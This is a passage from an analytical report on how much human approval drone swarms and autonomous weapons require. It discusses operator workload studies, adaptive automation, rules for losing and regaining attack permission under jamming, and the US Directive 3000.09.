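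When operators could set the prompt rate themselves, the designer's default still mattered. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) gave 29 people a dial that could set the interval between prompts anywhere from 1 to 360 seconds, or turn the prompts off. People changed the setting in 54 of 87 sessions, but usually stayed near the starting value. When the dial started at 30, 45 and 120 seconds, the median intervals over a session were 30, 45 and 93 seconds. Faster starting rates led to significantly lower performance. People changed the slowest setting most often, and those changes tended to shorten the interval, so they sometimes wanted more prompts.

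### Why more drones may not mean more work

In an undated NASA presentation, Sadler and Brandt say that controlling several aircraft considerably increases workload and reduces situational awareness. Recent studies of highly automated fleets have found much smaller effects.

Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, studied pilots at Wing, a drone delivery company. Six pilots supervised simulated deliveries for an hour at a time and had to deal with crewed aircraft nearby and a change in the weather. Wearable sensors supplied an estimate of workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with overload starting at 60:

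| Launch sites | Average number of drones in flight | Average workload |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 28.5 |
| 24 | 31 | 29.4 |
| 24 | 76 | 29.2 |

Even a model that the researchers had adapted for such fleets did not predict the result. In the model, workload grows with the logarithm of the number of drones, so going from about 30 drones to 76 adds only 18 per cent. It predicted workloads of 78 for the smaller fleet and 92 for the larger, both well into overload.

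Adams and her co-authors say that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance. That claim is too strong for a study of six people, all of whom worked with the largest fleet in their second session, after practising with a smaller one. Wing also helped design the study. But the measured workloads are so similar, and so far below the overload threshold, that adding drones seems unlikely to have a large effect in this job.

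The pilots' job explains much of the result. Wing's drones handle most events without help, and the pilots mainly watched the airspace and decided whether to pause the whole operation, rather than approving each drone's actions. In the queue above, load is the number of drones times the requests each one makes times the time each request takes. Adding a drone that makes almost no requests therefore barely changes the load, but six drones that constantly request approval could overload the same operator.

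Later work supports this interpretation. Giolando, Bhagat Smith and Burgess found in *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (2025) that the number of delivery drones had a small effect on workload, and that other visual and mental demands of the task seemed to matter more. According to Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025), Adams said in a talk that communication requirements, rather than the number of aircraft, drive workload and performance.

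Porat and colleagues similarly found that experienced operators could monitor the health of up to 15 drones but manage the missions and cameras of only three. The figure for health monitoring depended on the display. When operators had to compare 13 readings with a paper checklist, checking a single drone took about five minutes.

Larger numbers are possible if some overload is acceptable. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a military field exercise in which one commander completed missions with 100 robots. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, though Adams says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that this lasted only a few minutes at a time. That may be tolerable for a commander who can let the robots carry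 on, but several 30-second veto windows could expire in that time.

The number of drones may also change during a mission. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and asked them which colour of drone had disappeared. Small changes in swarm size between clips had little effect on accuracy, but people did worse after a jump of eight or more drones than after no change. They also tended to report higher workload after a small decrease than after no change. If this holds for real missions, an operator who takes over a colleague's drones may need a moment before answering the drones' requests. But the task involved only watching, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most of that.

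Operators' estimates of their own capacity are not a good substitute for measuring it. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), people thought they could manage 7.5 drones with software that advised them what to do next, and 6.8 without it. The higher estimate shows that they liked the help, but it doesn't establish that they could have managed more drones with it.

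### Saving attention for high-risk actions

Low-risk requests delay high-risk ones. Suppose a search drone finds the launcher driving at 45 km/h, and the armed drone asks for permission to attack. With nine drones and a mean wait of 270 seconds, the launcher travels more than 3 kilometres before the operator looks at the request. With a mean wait of 7 seconds, it travels less than 100 metres. A designer who requires consent for every search leg as a precaution may therefore cause the operator to miss the launcher or rush the decision about the logging truck.

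The earlier rule for when to ask for approval treated the burden of each request, *c*, as fixed, but in a queue it depends on how busy the operator already is. In the M/M/1 model, one extra request adds a total of about 8 seconds to the waits of later requests at 18 per cent load, nearly two minutes at 60 per cent, and about 45 minutes at 90 per cent. An approval worth requiring with two drones may therefore do more harm than good with nine.

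The software could instead keep all the requests and put the high-risk ones first. If a fifth of the requests from nine drones are high-risk, and the operator always finishes the current review before starting another, the mean wait for a high-risk request falls from 270 seconds to about 33. Sorting therefore provides most of the benefit. However, low-risk requests then wait about 330 seconds on average, and many will be out of date by the time they are reviewed. The operator is also still busy 90 per cent of the time. Approving plans as a group reduces the number of requests, though each review takes longer. Where a mistake would do little harm and the action is easy to undo, not asking for approval is usually better than sorting or grouping requests.

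#### When the operator is rarely asked

An operator who gets few requests may lose track of the mission. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, describe a long-standing view that automation turns operators into monitors and so makes lapses of attention more likely, however good the display is. Some pilots in the Wing study may have had such lapses. Although their workload was low and they knew roughly when to expect a weather update, some took a while to notice it, and a few had still not paused deliveries more than two minutes after it appeared.

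*Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (2013) reports a four-hour experiment in which the vehicles needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants spent almost half the time distracted. Yet four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. The second-best scored only 1 per cent below the winner by checking the vehicles periodically and letting his attention wander in between. Distraction did not always ruin performance, at least when a quick look showed what the vehicles needed. An attack request may need more than a quick look, because the operator may have to know what has happened over the past ten minutes.

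This is a good argument against removing almost every request, but a weaker one against removing most of them. In the queue example, the operator of nine drones still receives a request about every three minutes after 80 per cent of requests are removed. The danger is greater for an operator whose only task is to approve attacks and who may wait hours for the first request.

Adding trivial approvals would keep that operator busy, but could also teach them to press "approve" without thinking. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012) compared four-hour sessions with and without alerts. The results suggest that alerts can help people who are distracted for long periods, but may not suit those who can stay focused. It would probably be better to give the operator useful work that keeps them familiar with the mission,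 such as deciding where the drones should search next. The replanning experiment suggests that people are good at this, and an operator who has been directing the search is more likely to know that loggers are working in the valley.

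## Changing the approval level during a mission

Approval levels that suit one part of a mission may not suit the next. For the first hour, the operator of the drones over the valley has time to review every request properly. Then a storm sends two drones home, a third loses its satellite position, and requests start to queue. A designer can fix every level before take-off and accept a poor fit for part of the mission, or let the levels change in flight, which requires rules about who may change them and what should prompt a change.

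### Who changes the level

Automation is adaptable if the operator changes its level during the mission, and adaptive if the system does. In mixed-initiative designs, both can change it. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) reviews the weaknesses of these arrangements. Changing levels by hand takes time, and an overloaded operator has little to spare. Some operators restrict the software heavily and lose time, while others restrict it so little that it departs from what they wanted. If the drones have worked well so far, the operator is unlikely to notice when they start to fail, and so is unlikely to take back control.

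Adaptive automation spares the operator this work, but the system may make the wrong change, and Hussein and colleagues note that sudden changes can be inappropriate or annoying. An unnoticed change in approval level can have much worse effects. For example, an operator may ignore a request, expecting the drone to stay where it is because the action requires consent. If the system has switched that action to a veto, the drone will leave instead.

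Some mixed designs, such as the PACT contracts and the Dutch naval working agreements, let people set limits in advance and let the system change the approval level within them. The system could also remove a drone's permissions by itself but need the operator's agreement to add any. A mistaken reduction would cause some unnecessary requests and delays, whereas a mistaken increase could cause an unwanted attack.

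### What triggers a change

Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) developed a framework for the triggers that adaptive systems can use, which Hussein and colleagues summarize in five categories. In the search over the valley, they might work like this:

| Trigger | Example | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The operator falls behind on requests | Search legs no longer need approval |
| System | One drone's radio link becomes unreliable | That drone may no longer follow vehicles |
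| Environment | Smoke drifts across the valley | The operator has to confirm every vehicle label |
| Task or mission | The search ends and an attack begins | Moving the armed drone now needs consent |
| Place or time | A drone comes within a kilometre of the village | Following a truck needs consent instead of allowing a veto |

Software can measure some of these directly. It can count the radio messages that arrive and, if the drone knows its position, compare that position with a map. The operator's state is harder to measure. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) lists possible signs that an operator needs more automation: critical events, the operator's performance, physiological signals, models of the operator's thinking, and combinations of these.

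Performance is a convenient measure because the control station can easily record how quickly the operator finishes each task, but it can mislead. Crystal Miller's *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger* (2013) describes a participant in an earlier experiment who rushed through checks on the drones' health because they were easier than analysing images. The quick answers counted as good performance and kept the automation at a low level, to the detriment of the other tasks.

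Even if workload were measured directly, someone would still have to decide how much is too much. Hussein and colleagues cite research in which the right threshold depended on both the person and the task. Letting workload rise further before the automation stepped in made the operator busier, but only in some tasks did it also improve the operator's awareness of the situation.

### When workload and risk disagree

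Suppose the storm arrives just as the software identifies a probable launcher. A workload trigger would relieve the operator by moving some actions from consent to veto. If it also moved the attack to veto, the armed drone would start a countdown when the operator was least likely to see it.

In the earlier queue example, going from six drones to nine doubled the share of missed countdowns, and a veto on attacks became little better than no approval. The same overload would add only about 0.14 to the expected loss from a search leg.

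The two triggers therefore conflict only if they control the same action. High workload is a reason to remove some requests, and risk is a good way to choose which ones. During the storm, the software could stop requesting approval for search legs and camera angles while still waiting for consent to attack. This fails if every remaining request is high-risk, for example when three armed drones each request permission to attack a different target. The drones then have to hold their attacks until the operator or a colleague can review the requests, and some targets may escape.

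More automation may not save time. In an early Air Force experiment that Ruff and Calhoun describe, people took longer to route drones when automation was high because they stopped to check the software's imperfect suggestions. Raising automation when the operator is busy helps only if the operator can safely skip such checks.

Crystal Miller tested a trigger that accounted for the importance of tasks. Thirty-two volunteers supervised several simulated drones while the software switched image analysis between three levels of automation. It based these changes on how quickly people completed image analysis and four other tasks: spotting a red aircraft, assigning images to drones, changing routes and checking the drones' health.

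In the unweighted version, every task counted equally. After each change of level, a net total of three slow responses raised the automation, and a net total of two fast ones lowered it. In the weighted version, a slow response to the red aircraft counted five times as much as a slow response to a health check. Miller calculated the weights from each task's priority and how often it occurred, so that a frequent but unimportant task could not dominate.

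The two versions did not differ significantly in overall performance, but people with the weighted version were significantly less surprised by the automation and tended to think that its changes matched their performance better. In effect, when people had trouble with the most important task, a less important one became more automated. This resembles the arrangement suggested for the storm, although no decision in the experiment carried the risk of an attack.

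### The Air Force experiments

Ruff and Calhoun summarize a series of experiments, including Miller's, that all used the same Air Force simulation. Several of them tested the effect of giving two linked tasks different levels of automation. Whenever new targets needed photographing, participants assigned the targets to drones and then changed the drones' routes. Each task had either low or high automation.

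People finished both tasks faster when the levels were similar than when one was low and the other high. They had reported a fairly low workload, so the researchers repeated the experiment with harder and more frequent tasks. People again performed better with similar levels, this time on several tasks.

Ruff and Calhoun connect this to mode errors, mistakes people make when they are wrong about the automation's current setting. For example, someone who has just watched the software assign the images by itself might wait for it to change the routes too, even though it needs their input first. This explanation is reasonable, but it is an inference from performance, and the summary does not report how often people mistook the setting. Switching between two ways of working might also slow people down even if they always know which one applies.

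In the harder experiment, participants using high automation tended to miss a routing error after a series of trials in which the software had worked correctly. They did better with unreliable routing when automation was low and they were more involved in the task. Matching two automation levels by raising both could therefore reduce mode errors but make people less likely to catch the software's mistakes.

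#### Adaptive and fixed levels

The series then compared fixed levels with levels that changed according to the operator's performance. The changing levels improved performance on image analysis and other tasks, and participants preferred them. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), which combined studies from 2000 to 2025 in industrially relevant settings, similarly found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety.

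However, the system raised the level more often than it lowered it. According to Ruff and Calhoun, the automation helped people perform better at high levels, which made it harder to meet the threshold for reducing the automation. This explanation makes sense if the threshold was based on how well people normally perform at each level. If the threshold was the same at every level, better performance should have reduced the automation. Either way, participants spent more time at levels where they were more likely to become complacent.

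The researchers then made it easier to lower the level than to raise it. The adaptive version still produced faster and more accurate image analysis than the fixed one, and it kept participants at lower levels. A similar drift in approval levels could turn a temporary veto into the normal arrangement. If few problems come to light under the veto, a performance trigger may not restore consent, even though the operator has stopped looking for them.

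#### Changes by the clock

*Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) tested whether adaptive levels might have helped simply because any change keeps people alert. The study compared two groups, with 24 participants in total. The level of image analysis changed with performance in one group and after set amounts of time in the other, at a rate taken from an earlier adaptive study. The groups did not differ significantly in performance.

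That result weakens the case for performance triggers but does not rule out a benefit, because an experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate one. The performance group also had significantly more changes, so the groups differed in both the number and the timing of changes. Ruff and colleagues recommended a "yoked" follow-up, in which each person in the clock group would receive the same changes at the same times as a partner in the performance group. Any remaining difference would then come from matching the changes to the person's own performance.

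If changing the level on a timetable really does work as well, it has the practical advantages of being easier to build and letting operators learn when to expect changes. But it would be a poor way to choose an approval level for an attack, because the risk to people near the target does not change on a schedule.

#### When operators choose

Another experiment compared adaptive levels, which the system changes, with adaptable ones, which the operator changes. When people could set the image-analysis level themselves, they detected changes on the display slightly better but took slightly longer to analyse the images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that choosing the level may help keep people alert and involved, but with some extra work.

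Personality was strongly related to the choice. Highly extraverted participants chose the highest level, at which the software acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted participants chose the middle level, at which it waited for their consent. A designer can probably leave the level to the operator's preference for labelling photographs, but doing so for attacks would make the protection of bystanders depend on who was on duty. Setting a minimum form of approval for each class of action, as suggested earlier, would prevent this.

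Operators seem to like being able to change levels during a mission. In interviews and demonstrations of an interface called FLEX-IT, 19 drone operators responded well to switching between flying by hand and calling automated plays by voice. A later usability test, with pilots and video gamers controlling several drones, found that the interface needed to be easier to use and more flexible. Neither study tested whether people noticed every change of level.

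### Can the operator keep track?

These results raise a serious objection to matching approval to risk. If every action has its own approval level, and the levels change with place, workload and sensor quality, the operator may not know which rule applies. Ruff and Calhoun warn that such fine adjustments could cancel out the benefits of automation.

The danger is especially clear with consent and veto, because not responding blocks the action under consent but allows it under veto. Suppose one drone is near the village and needs consent to follow a truck, while another is over empty forest and will follow a truck unless the operator vetoes it. When both send a request, the operator wants both drones to stay in their areas but remembers only the rule for the village, and so ignores both requests, which lets the second drone leave.

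One way to reduce such mistakes is to use few levels. Ten kinds of action with three possible levels each allow 59,049 combinations. Sorting the actions into three groups, with one level per group, reduces that to 27. This should make the rules easier to learn, but the Air Force results give this idea only limited support, because mixed levels caused trouble even though each task had just two possible settings.

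Those results better support giving the same approval level to tasks the operator performs one after another. For example, confirming a target and approving an attack could both require consent. The operator would answer some extra requests but would not have to remember where the rule changes. Ruff and Calhoun leave open whether people would cope better with smaller differences between levels, and how to tell whether levels on two tasks are equivalent.

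Designers can also make the settings visible, as *FleetScape* does for building inspection. When an operator takes manual control of a drone, a yellow marker appears on the 3D model and the small map, and the word "Manual" appears on the fleet's status board and the drone's control panel. The operator can fly only one drone manually at a time. Six experienced pilots tried the system, and the study concludes that it made changes of control mode clearer.

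That is encouraging, but the study did not compare the interface with any other and did not count mode errors. The displays also did not keep pilots from losing track of a larger fleet. When the researchers paused the simulation and asked about the drones' status, pilots scored an average of 0.86 out of 1 with five drones, 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. With fifteen, some pilots stopped trying to optimize the plan and mostly responded to alerts.

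Visible settings may work better if changes to them are also predictable. The control station in Miller's experiment displayed the current level in a status bar and a separate panel, but people still found the automation less surprising when the trigger for changing the level reflected the importance of their tasks. Johnson found that trust was healthier when systems made changes transparent and let people override them quickly. Poorly timed or unexplained changes based on performance could erode that trust. These findings are about surprise and trust, so they support visible settings but don't show how many mode errors such settings would prevent.

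A third possibility is to change levels only at mission boundaries, such as when the search ends or a drone enters a new area. The operator could then review the new settings before relying on them. None of these experiments tested this directly. The comparison with clock-timed changes suggests that levels need not respond continuously to performance, but those changes came in the middle of a task. The adaptive systems changed levels during tasks and still did better than fixed ones, so frequent changes are not always harmful, at least when they affect only one task.

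Mission boundaries seem a sensible time to give drones more freedom, but waiting for the next boundary to take it away is too slow. A drone that can no longer identify its target should not keep its permission to attack until the search ends.

### Losing and regaining permission

Designers have to decide when a drone that has lost a permission can regain it. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, takes up this question in an August 2026 commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point. His example is a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Jamming interrupts the munition's radio link and satellite navigation, and smoke obscures its sensors, so the software correctly reduces its permissions. If the link then returns for a moment, and the software restores permissions as readily as it reduced them, the munition may regain full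 permission to attack.

An enemy could exploit this by jamming intermittently and using the pauses to control when the munition may attack. Intermittent jamming can also be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate. Even without jamming, a weak signal can switch a drone repeatedly between two permission states, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping".

His answer is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." Before the mission, designers specify the conditions for each kind of action, such as working sensors, a recent position fix and a consistent identification of the target. If a mandatory condition fails, the drone immediately loses permission for that action. It regains permission only through lasting evidence, confirmation from an independent source, new operator input, or some combination of these.

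The restored permission also lapses if the target track, the navigation data or the version of the recognition software changes before the drone acts, because the permission was based on the earlier evidence. Testers should try to defeat the recovery rule, for example with pulses of jamming, and record how the drone's permissions change. A test that checks only whether jamming causes target recognition errors could miss a drone that regains permission too early.

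A short-range defence facing a mass attack needs a different recovery rule from a munition near civilians, so Oktenli does not propose one waiting time for every system. He offers no test results for his approach, but he argues that it already fits the US directive on weapon autonomy.

#### A link that flickers

Suppose the armed drone over the valley has advance approval to attack launchers inside a marked area, provided the operator can call it off by radio. Every five seconds, it measures how many test messages arrive from the ground station. A designer could use any of three rules:

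- With one threshold, the drone may attack whenever at least 70 per cent of messages arrive.
- With two thresholds, it loses permission below 70 per cent and regains it at 85 per cent.
- With two thresholds and a hold, the readings also have to stay at or above 85 per cent for 15 seconds before permission returns.

The thresholds and readings are invented:

| Time | Messages arriving | One threshold | Two thresholds | Two thresholds and a hold |
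|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 90% | May attack | May attack | May attack |
| 5 s | 66% | No | No | No |
| 10 s | 74% | May attack | No | No |
| 15 s | 68% | No | No | No |
| 20 s | 73% | May attack | No | No |
| 25 s | 64% | No | No | No |
| 30 s | 88% | May attack | May attack | No |
| 35 s | 71% | May attack | May attack | No |
| 40 s | 90% | May attack | May attack | No |
| 45 s | 92% | May attack | May attack | No |
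| 50 s | 91% | May attack | May attack | No |
| 55 s | 93% | May attack | May attack | May attack |

With one threshold, the permission changes six times in half a minute. Suppose that at seven seconds the operator sees two loggers climb out of the truck and presses "stop", but the message does not reach the drone. At ten seconds the drone regains permission, and it may drop its bomb before the ground station resends the stop order.

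The second threshold prevents this because the improvements at 10 and 20 seconds are too slight to restore permission. Engineers call such a gap between thresholds hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid turning the heating on and off every few moments. But the drone still regains permission after one good reading at 30 seconds, and the signal weakens again five seconds later. The hold delays the return of permission until the link has been good for a while. It also leaves the drone without permission for 50 seconds, during which a launcher driving at 45 km/h would travel 625 metres.

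A drone with a stable link may have switched to tracking a different truck. The hold would still restore its permission, but if the permission were tied to the original target track, the switch would require a new decision. A false satellite position could also look steady for 15 seconds, so checking it against landmarks in the camera image may be more useful than waiting longer.

#### Would jamming create safe areas?

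If drones lose permission to attack when an enemy jams them, the enemy could protect an area by jamming it continuously. Oktenli acknowledges this objection but replies that leaving a drone's permissions unchanged would only let the drone attack with less reliable information, without defeating the jamming.

He recommends deciding in advance what a drone may still do under these conditions. It might continue to navigate, track a target, relay data or return to a designated area without permission to attack. It could also keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed, while other kinds would need outside confirmation.

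This would make jammed drones more useful, but part of the objection would still apply. A launcher that the drones need outside confirmation to attack would be safe while the jamming lasted, even if it was about to fire at a town. Allowing attacks when several sensors agree would reduce that problem, but the sensors may share a weakness. A logging truck could look like a launcher on both an ordinary camera and an infrared camera.

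Jamming may also affect all five drones at once. If each then asks for more approvals, the operator will have a longer queue of requests and a worse radio link for answering them. The reduced permission state therefore needs to allow enough safe actions for the drones to carry on without asking. For example, a search drone could keep the launcher in view from a distance while the armed drone moves away and waits.

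### Counting the cost of a switch

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* derives the timing of a switch from its costs. In its model, either a person or an autonomous controller is in charge at any moment. The rule uses four quantities, with simpler symbols here than in the paper:

- *D* is how much more the rest of the task should cost under the machine than under the person.
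- *h* is the person's cost of switching, such as the effort of turning to a new task.
- *a* is the machine's cost of switching.
- *q* is the chance that the person succeeds in taking over without a request from the machine.

Suppose the machine is in control. An attempt by the person to take over has an expected saving of qD and costs h, so it is worthwhile if D is greater than h/q. If the machine also requests the handover, the person takes over for certain, and the total switching cost is h + a. Adding the request is worthwhile if D is greater than a/(1 − q). It therefore makes sense for the person to take over without a request only when D lies between these two values. Such a range exists only if

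q ≥ h/(h + a)

This threshold is the basis for the paper's advice to alert people who are unlikely to step in. A person who is already in control hands over control only by agreement, and only if the machine would save more than h + a.

The paper's test uses h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, which gives a threshold of 0.6 for q. If q is 0.7, the person should take over when D exceeds about 0.43, and the machine should request a handover when D exceeds about 0.67. The person should give control back only when the machine's advantage exceeds 0.5. Between these points, whoever is in control keeps it. This leaves a gap like the one between the two radio thresholds, but it is calculated from the costs instead of guessed by a designer.

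The test simulated a drone that could move only up and down. It had to descend to a set altitude within three seconds. The "person" was also simulated, as a controller that corrected errors faster but at greater cost. The researchers set q to 0.3 at the start, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 at the end. They report these averages, with costs from 1,000 runs:

| Strategy | Total cost | Switches | Time under the simulated person |
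|---|---|---|---|
| Machine always in control | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Person always in control | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Switch when the error crosses a fixed threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Cost-based rule | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

The cost-based rule resulted in a cost about 6 per cent lower than leaving the person in control and 11 per cent lower than leaving the machine in control. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35 and 47 per cent, which do not match its own results. It also attributes the fixed threshold's poor result to unnecessary switches. That strategy switched only about half as often as the cost-based rule, so bad timing is a more likely explanation.

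A real operator could hardly take over and hand back a drone within three seconds, so the test shows only that the mathematics works in a simple case. The model is still useful for thinking about the storm over the valley. When the operator is busy, *h* rises, because attending to one drone means neglecting the others, and *q* probably falls. Both are reasons to leave the machine in control. A greater risk of harm raises *D* if the operator is likely to make the better decision, which is a reason to involve them. Using the model to weigh these reasons against each other requires estimates of all four quantities.

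Estimating *q* may be the hardest part. The paper suggests recording how often the operator takes over without a request from the machine. But an operator who never takes over may be inattentive, or may be watching software that has made no mistakes. The exercises suggested earlier, which use deliberate errors to test approvals, could distinguish the two cases.

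## Military practice from reconnaissance to target engagement

The main US rule on autonomy in weapons contains no cost formula of this kind. Armed forces more often tie approval to the stage of the mission, so that software flies and searches with little supervision and a person decides whether to attack. This division works as a first approximation, but the early stages can also cause harm, and they supply most of the information the person uses to decide.

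### Eight steps and their risks

The search for the launcher passes through eight steps. Forces and missions differ, so the last column gives only a typical arrangement.

| Step | What can go wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | The drone crosses a border or crashes | The route, yes; the incident, no | A commander sets limits and software flies |
| Search | The drones miss ground or reveal the search | They can search again, but the enemy stays warned | The operator sets the area and software divides it |
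| Detection | Software overlooks the launcher | Only if another drone passes | Software |
| Identification | A logging truck gets the label "launcher" | Yes, until someone acts on the label | Software suggests and a person confirms |
| Tracking | The drone switches to a different truck | Yes, if someone notices | Software, within the operator's limits |
| Nominating a target | The wrong truck goes on the target list | Yes, before the attack | Staff or software propose and a commander accepts |
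| Engagement | The attack kills the wrong people | No | A commander, or an operator with delegated authority |
| Damage assessment | A false report leads to a second attack | The report, yes; the attack, no | An operator or analyst |

Only an attack is always irreversible, and the point of no return depends on the weapon. An operator cannot recall a bomb once it is falling. With early versions of the Switchblade 600, a US loitering munition, the human pilot gave up control only at the final dive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. An operator with such a weapon has longer to call off the attack, provided the radio link holds.

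#### Harm without a weapon

An unarmed drone can bring two countries close to war. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the aircraft had entered its airspace, while the United States said it had stayed over international waters. President Trump approved retaliatory strikes, then called them off at the last moment. Software can easily fly such a route, but someone who understands the politics should approve how close the drone comes to the border.

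Surveillance can also endanger people on the ground. If a villager reports the launcher by phone and a drone is circling the village ten minutes later, the launcher's crew may guess that somebody reported them. Recalling the drone at that point does not help the villager. The operator may know about this danger when the software has no information about it, which is a good reason to require consent even for an unarmed flight.

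The danger at the detection step is that the software misses a launcher, so the operator is never asked about it. The designer can make the software more sensitive, but it will then flag more shadows and farm machinery, and the operator's queue will grow. The sensitivity setting, chosen long before take-off, therefore partly determines which decisions reach a human.

#### How a wrong label reaches the attack

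Suppose the drones film 100 trucks, of which two are launchers. The software recognizes 90 per cent of launchers and mistakes 5 per cent of other trucks for launchers. On average it reports 1.8 real launchers and 4.9 false ones. It labels about 95 per cent of the trucks correctly, but almost three-quarters of its launcher reports are wrong because launchers are rare.

A second look with the same accuracy would leave 1.62 real launchers and about 0.25 false ones, cutting the share of wrong reports to 13 per cent. This assumes that its errors are independent of those in the first look. If the same software analyses the same load of timber from a similar angle, it may repeat every error, and the share would stay near three-quarters. The figures are invented, but the effect is general. The risk of a wrong attack depends largely on how carefully someone checks the label during the search.

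People carry early mistakes forward too. On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, the US military followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because it believed the driver was preparing a bomb attack. A drone then struck the car and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The containers the driver had been loading held water. The Air Force's inspector general later blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, among other errors.

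A human approved that strike after hours in which anyone involved could have corrected the identification. They seem to have treated each new observation as support for the original suspicion when they should have used it as a test. The same thing could happen over the valley if the search drone reports a "probable launcher" and the target list records it as a "launcher". The person approving the attack would then see a more certain claim than anyone had made.

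The mistake persisted for a time after the attack. The military first cited a second explosion as evidence that the car had carried explosives, but investigators later thought a propane tank was the more likely cause. Errors in damage assessment matter even though the weapon has already landed. If the assessor repeats the original misidentification, the assessor will record the strike as a success, and estimates of the error rate based on those records will be too low.

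The distinction between safe reconnaissance and dangerous engagement therefore holds only for some actions. Turning a camera or searching an empty hillside carries little risk. Flying near a border, hovering over an informant's house, and confirming a label that will go on a target list are also reconnaissance, but they deserve more scrutiny.

### What the US directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, is the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to a primer by the Congressional Research Service (March 2026). The directive's central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

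The directive does not require a human to approve every strike, though many people read it that way. It defines an autonomous weapon system as any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after activation, and it sets conditions for building and using such weapons. The human judgment may come earlier, when a commander decides to activate the weapon in a particular place for a particular time.

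The directive also does not define "appropriate". In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained that the vagueness is deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. That is defensible, since a ship under missile attack and a drone over a village need different rules. But with no definition, two commanders could apply opposite approval levels to the same attack and both claim to follow the policy.

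#### Limits on an attack

Some other requirements are more definite. Testing and training must give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing.

Suppose the operator allows the armed drone to attack a launcher inside a marked square during the next 15 minutes. If the launcher drives out of the square, the drone must stop the attack or request approval to continue. If the radio link is also down, it must stop. This clause is the closest the directive comes to requiring consent in flight, and it applies only when the drone is about to exceed its limits. A drone that stays within them may attack without further approval, so a commander who sets a large area and a long period will rarely receive a request.

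The directive also requires the operator's screen to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, and to give feedback on the system's status. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules address mode errors, although a designer could meet them with either consent or veto.

#### Approving the weapon

The approvals the directive does require are mostly for types of weapon. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The same officials must approve it again before units receive it, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. A substantial change to the algorithms, the intended targets or the operating environment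 requires a new review.

This is the most distant form of advance approval. The officials may assess a weapon carefully, but they do so years before anyone uses it and know nothing about the truck in the valley. Their review can establish that the software usually recognizes launchers, but not that this vehicle is one.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review because an operator selects their targets. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided they select only materiel targets (objects, not people). A similar exemption covers weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles on operations. One drone in a group could therefore shoot down an interceptor aimed at another drone, under an operator's supervision, even if the defending drone's design had not passed the senior review, though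 the other rules would still apply to it.

The exemptions fit the earlier argument for automatic missile defence fairly well, especially because missiles carry no people. They fit it less well when the target is an aircraft that the software has classified as unmanned, possibly wrongly.

#### Gaps at the edges

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so on a plain reading it would not have covered the Global Hawk over the Gulf, and it does not cover the four camera drones over the valley as aircraft. Yet their software may select the truck that the fifth drone attacks. *Defining Autonomy*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs force, wherever that software runs. This seems right for a group of drones, because otherwise a designer could split one autonomous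 weapon into an unarmed drone that selects the target and an armed drone that attacks it, and reviewers might examine only the armed one.

The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is also uncertain. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage targets that an operator has selected, or "specific target groups" such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security points out that the Pentagon has not explained how narrowly an operator must define a group. "The three trucks on the forest road" is probably specific enough and "any armoured vehicle" probably is not, but much of what a drone operator might want to approve falls between the two.

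#### The 2026 revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and required a review every year after that to keep the policy up to date with AI. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest available statement of the policy.

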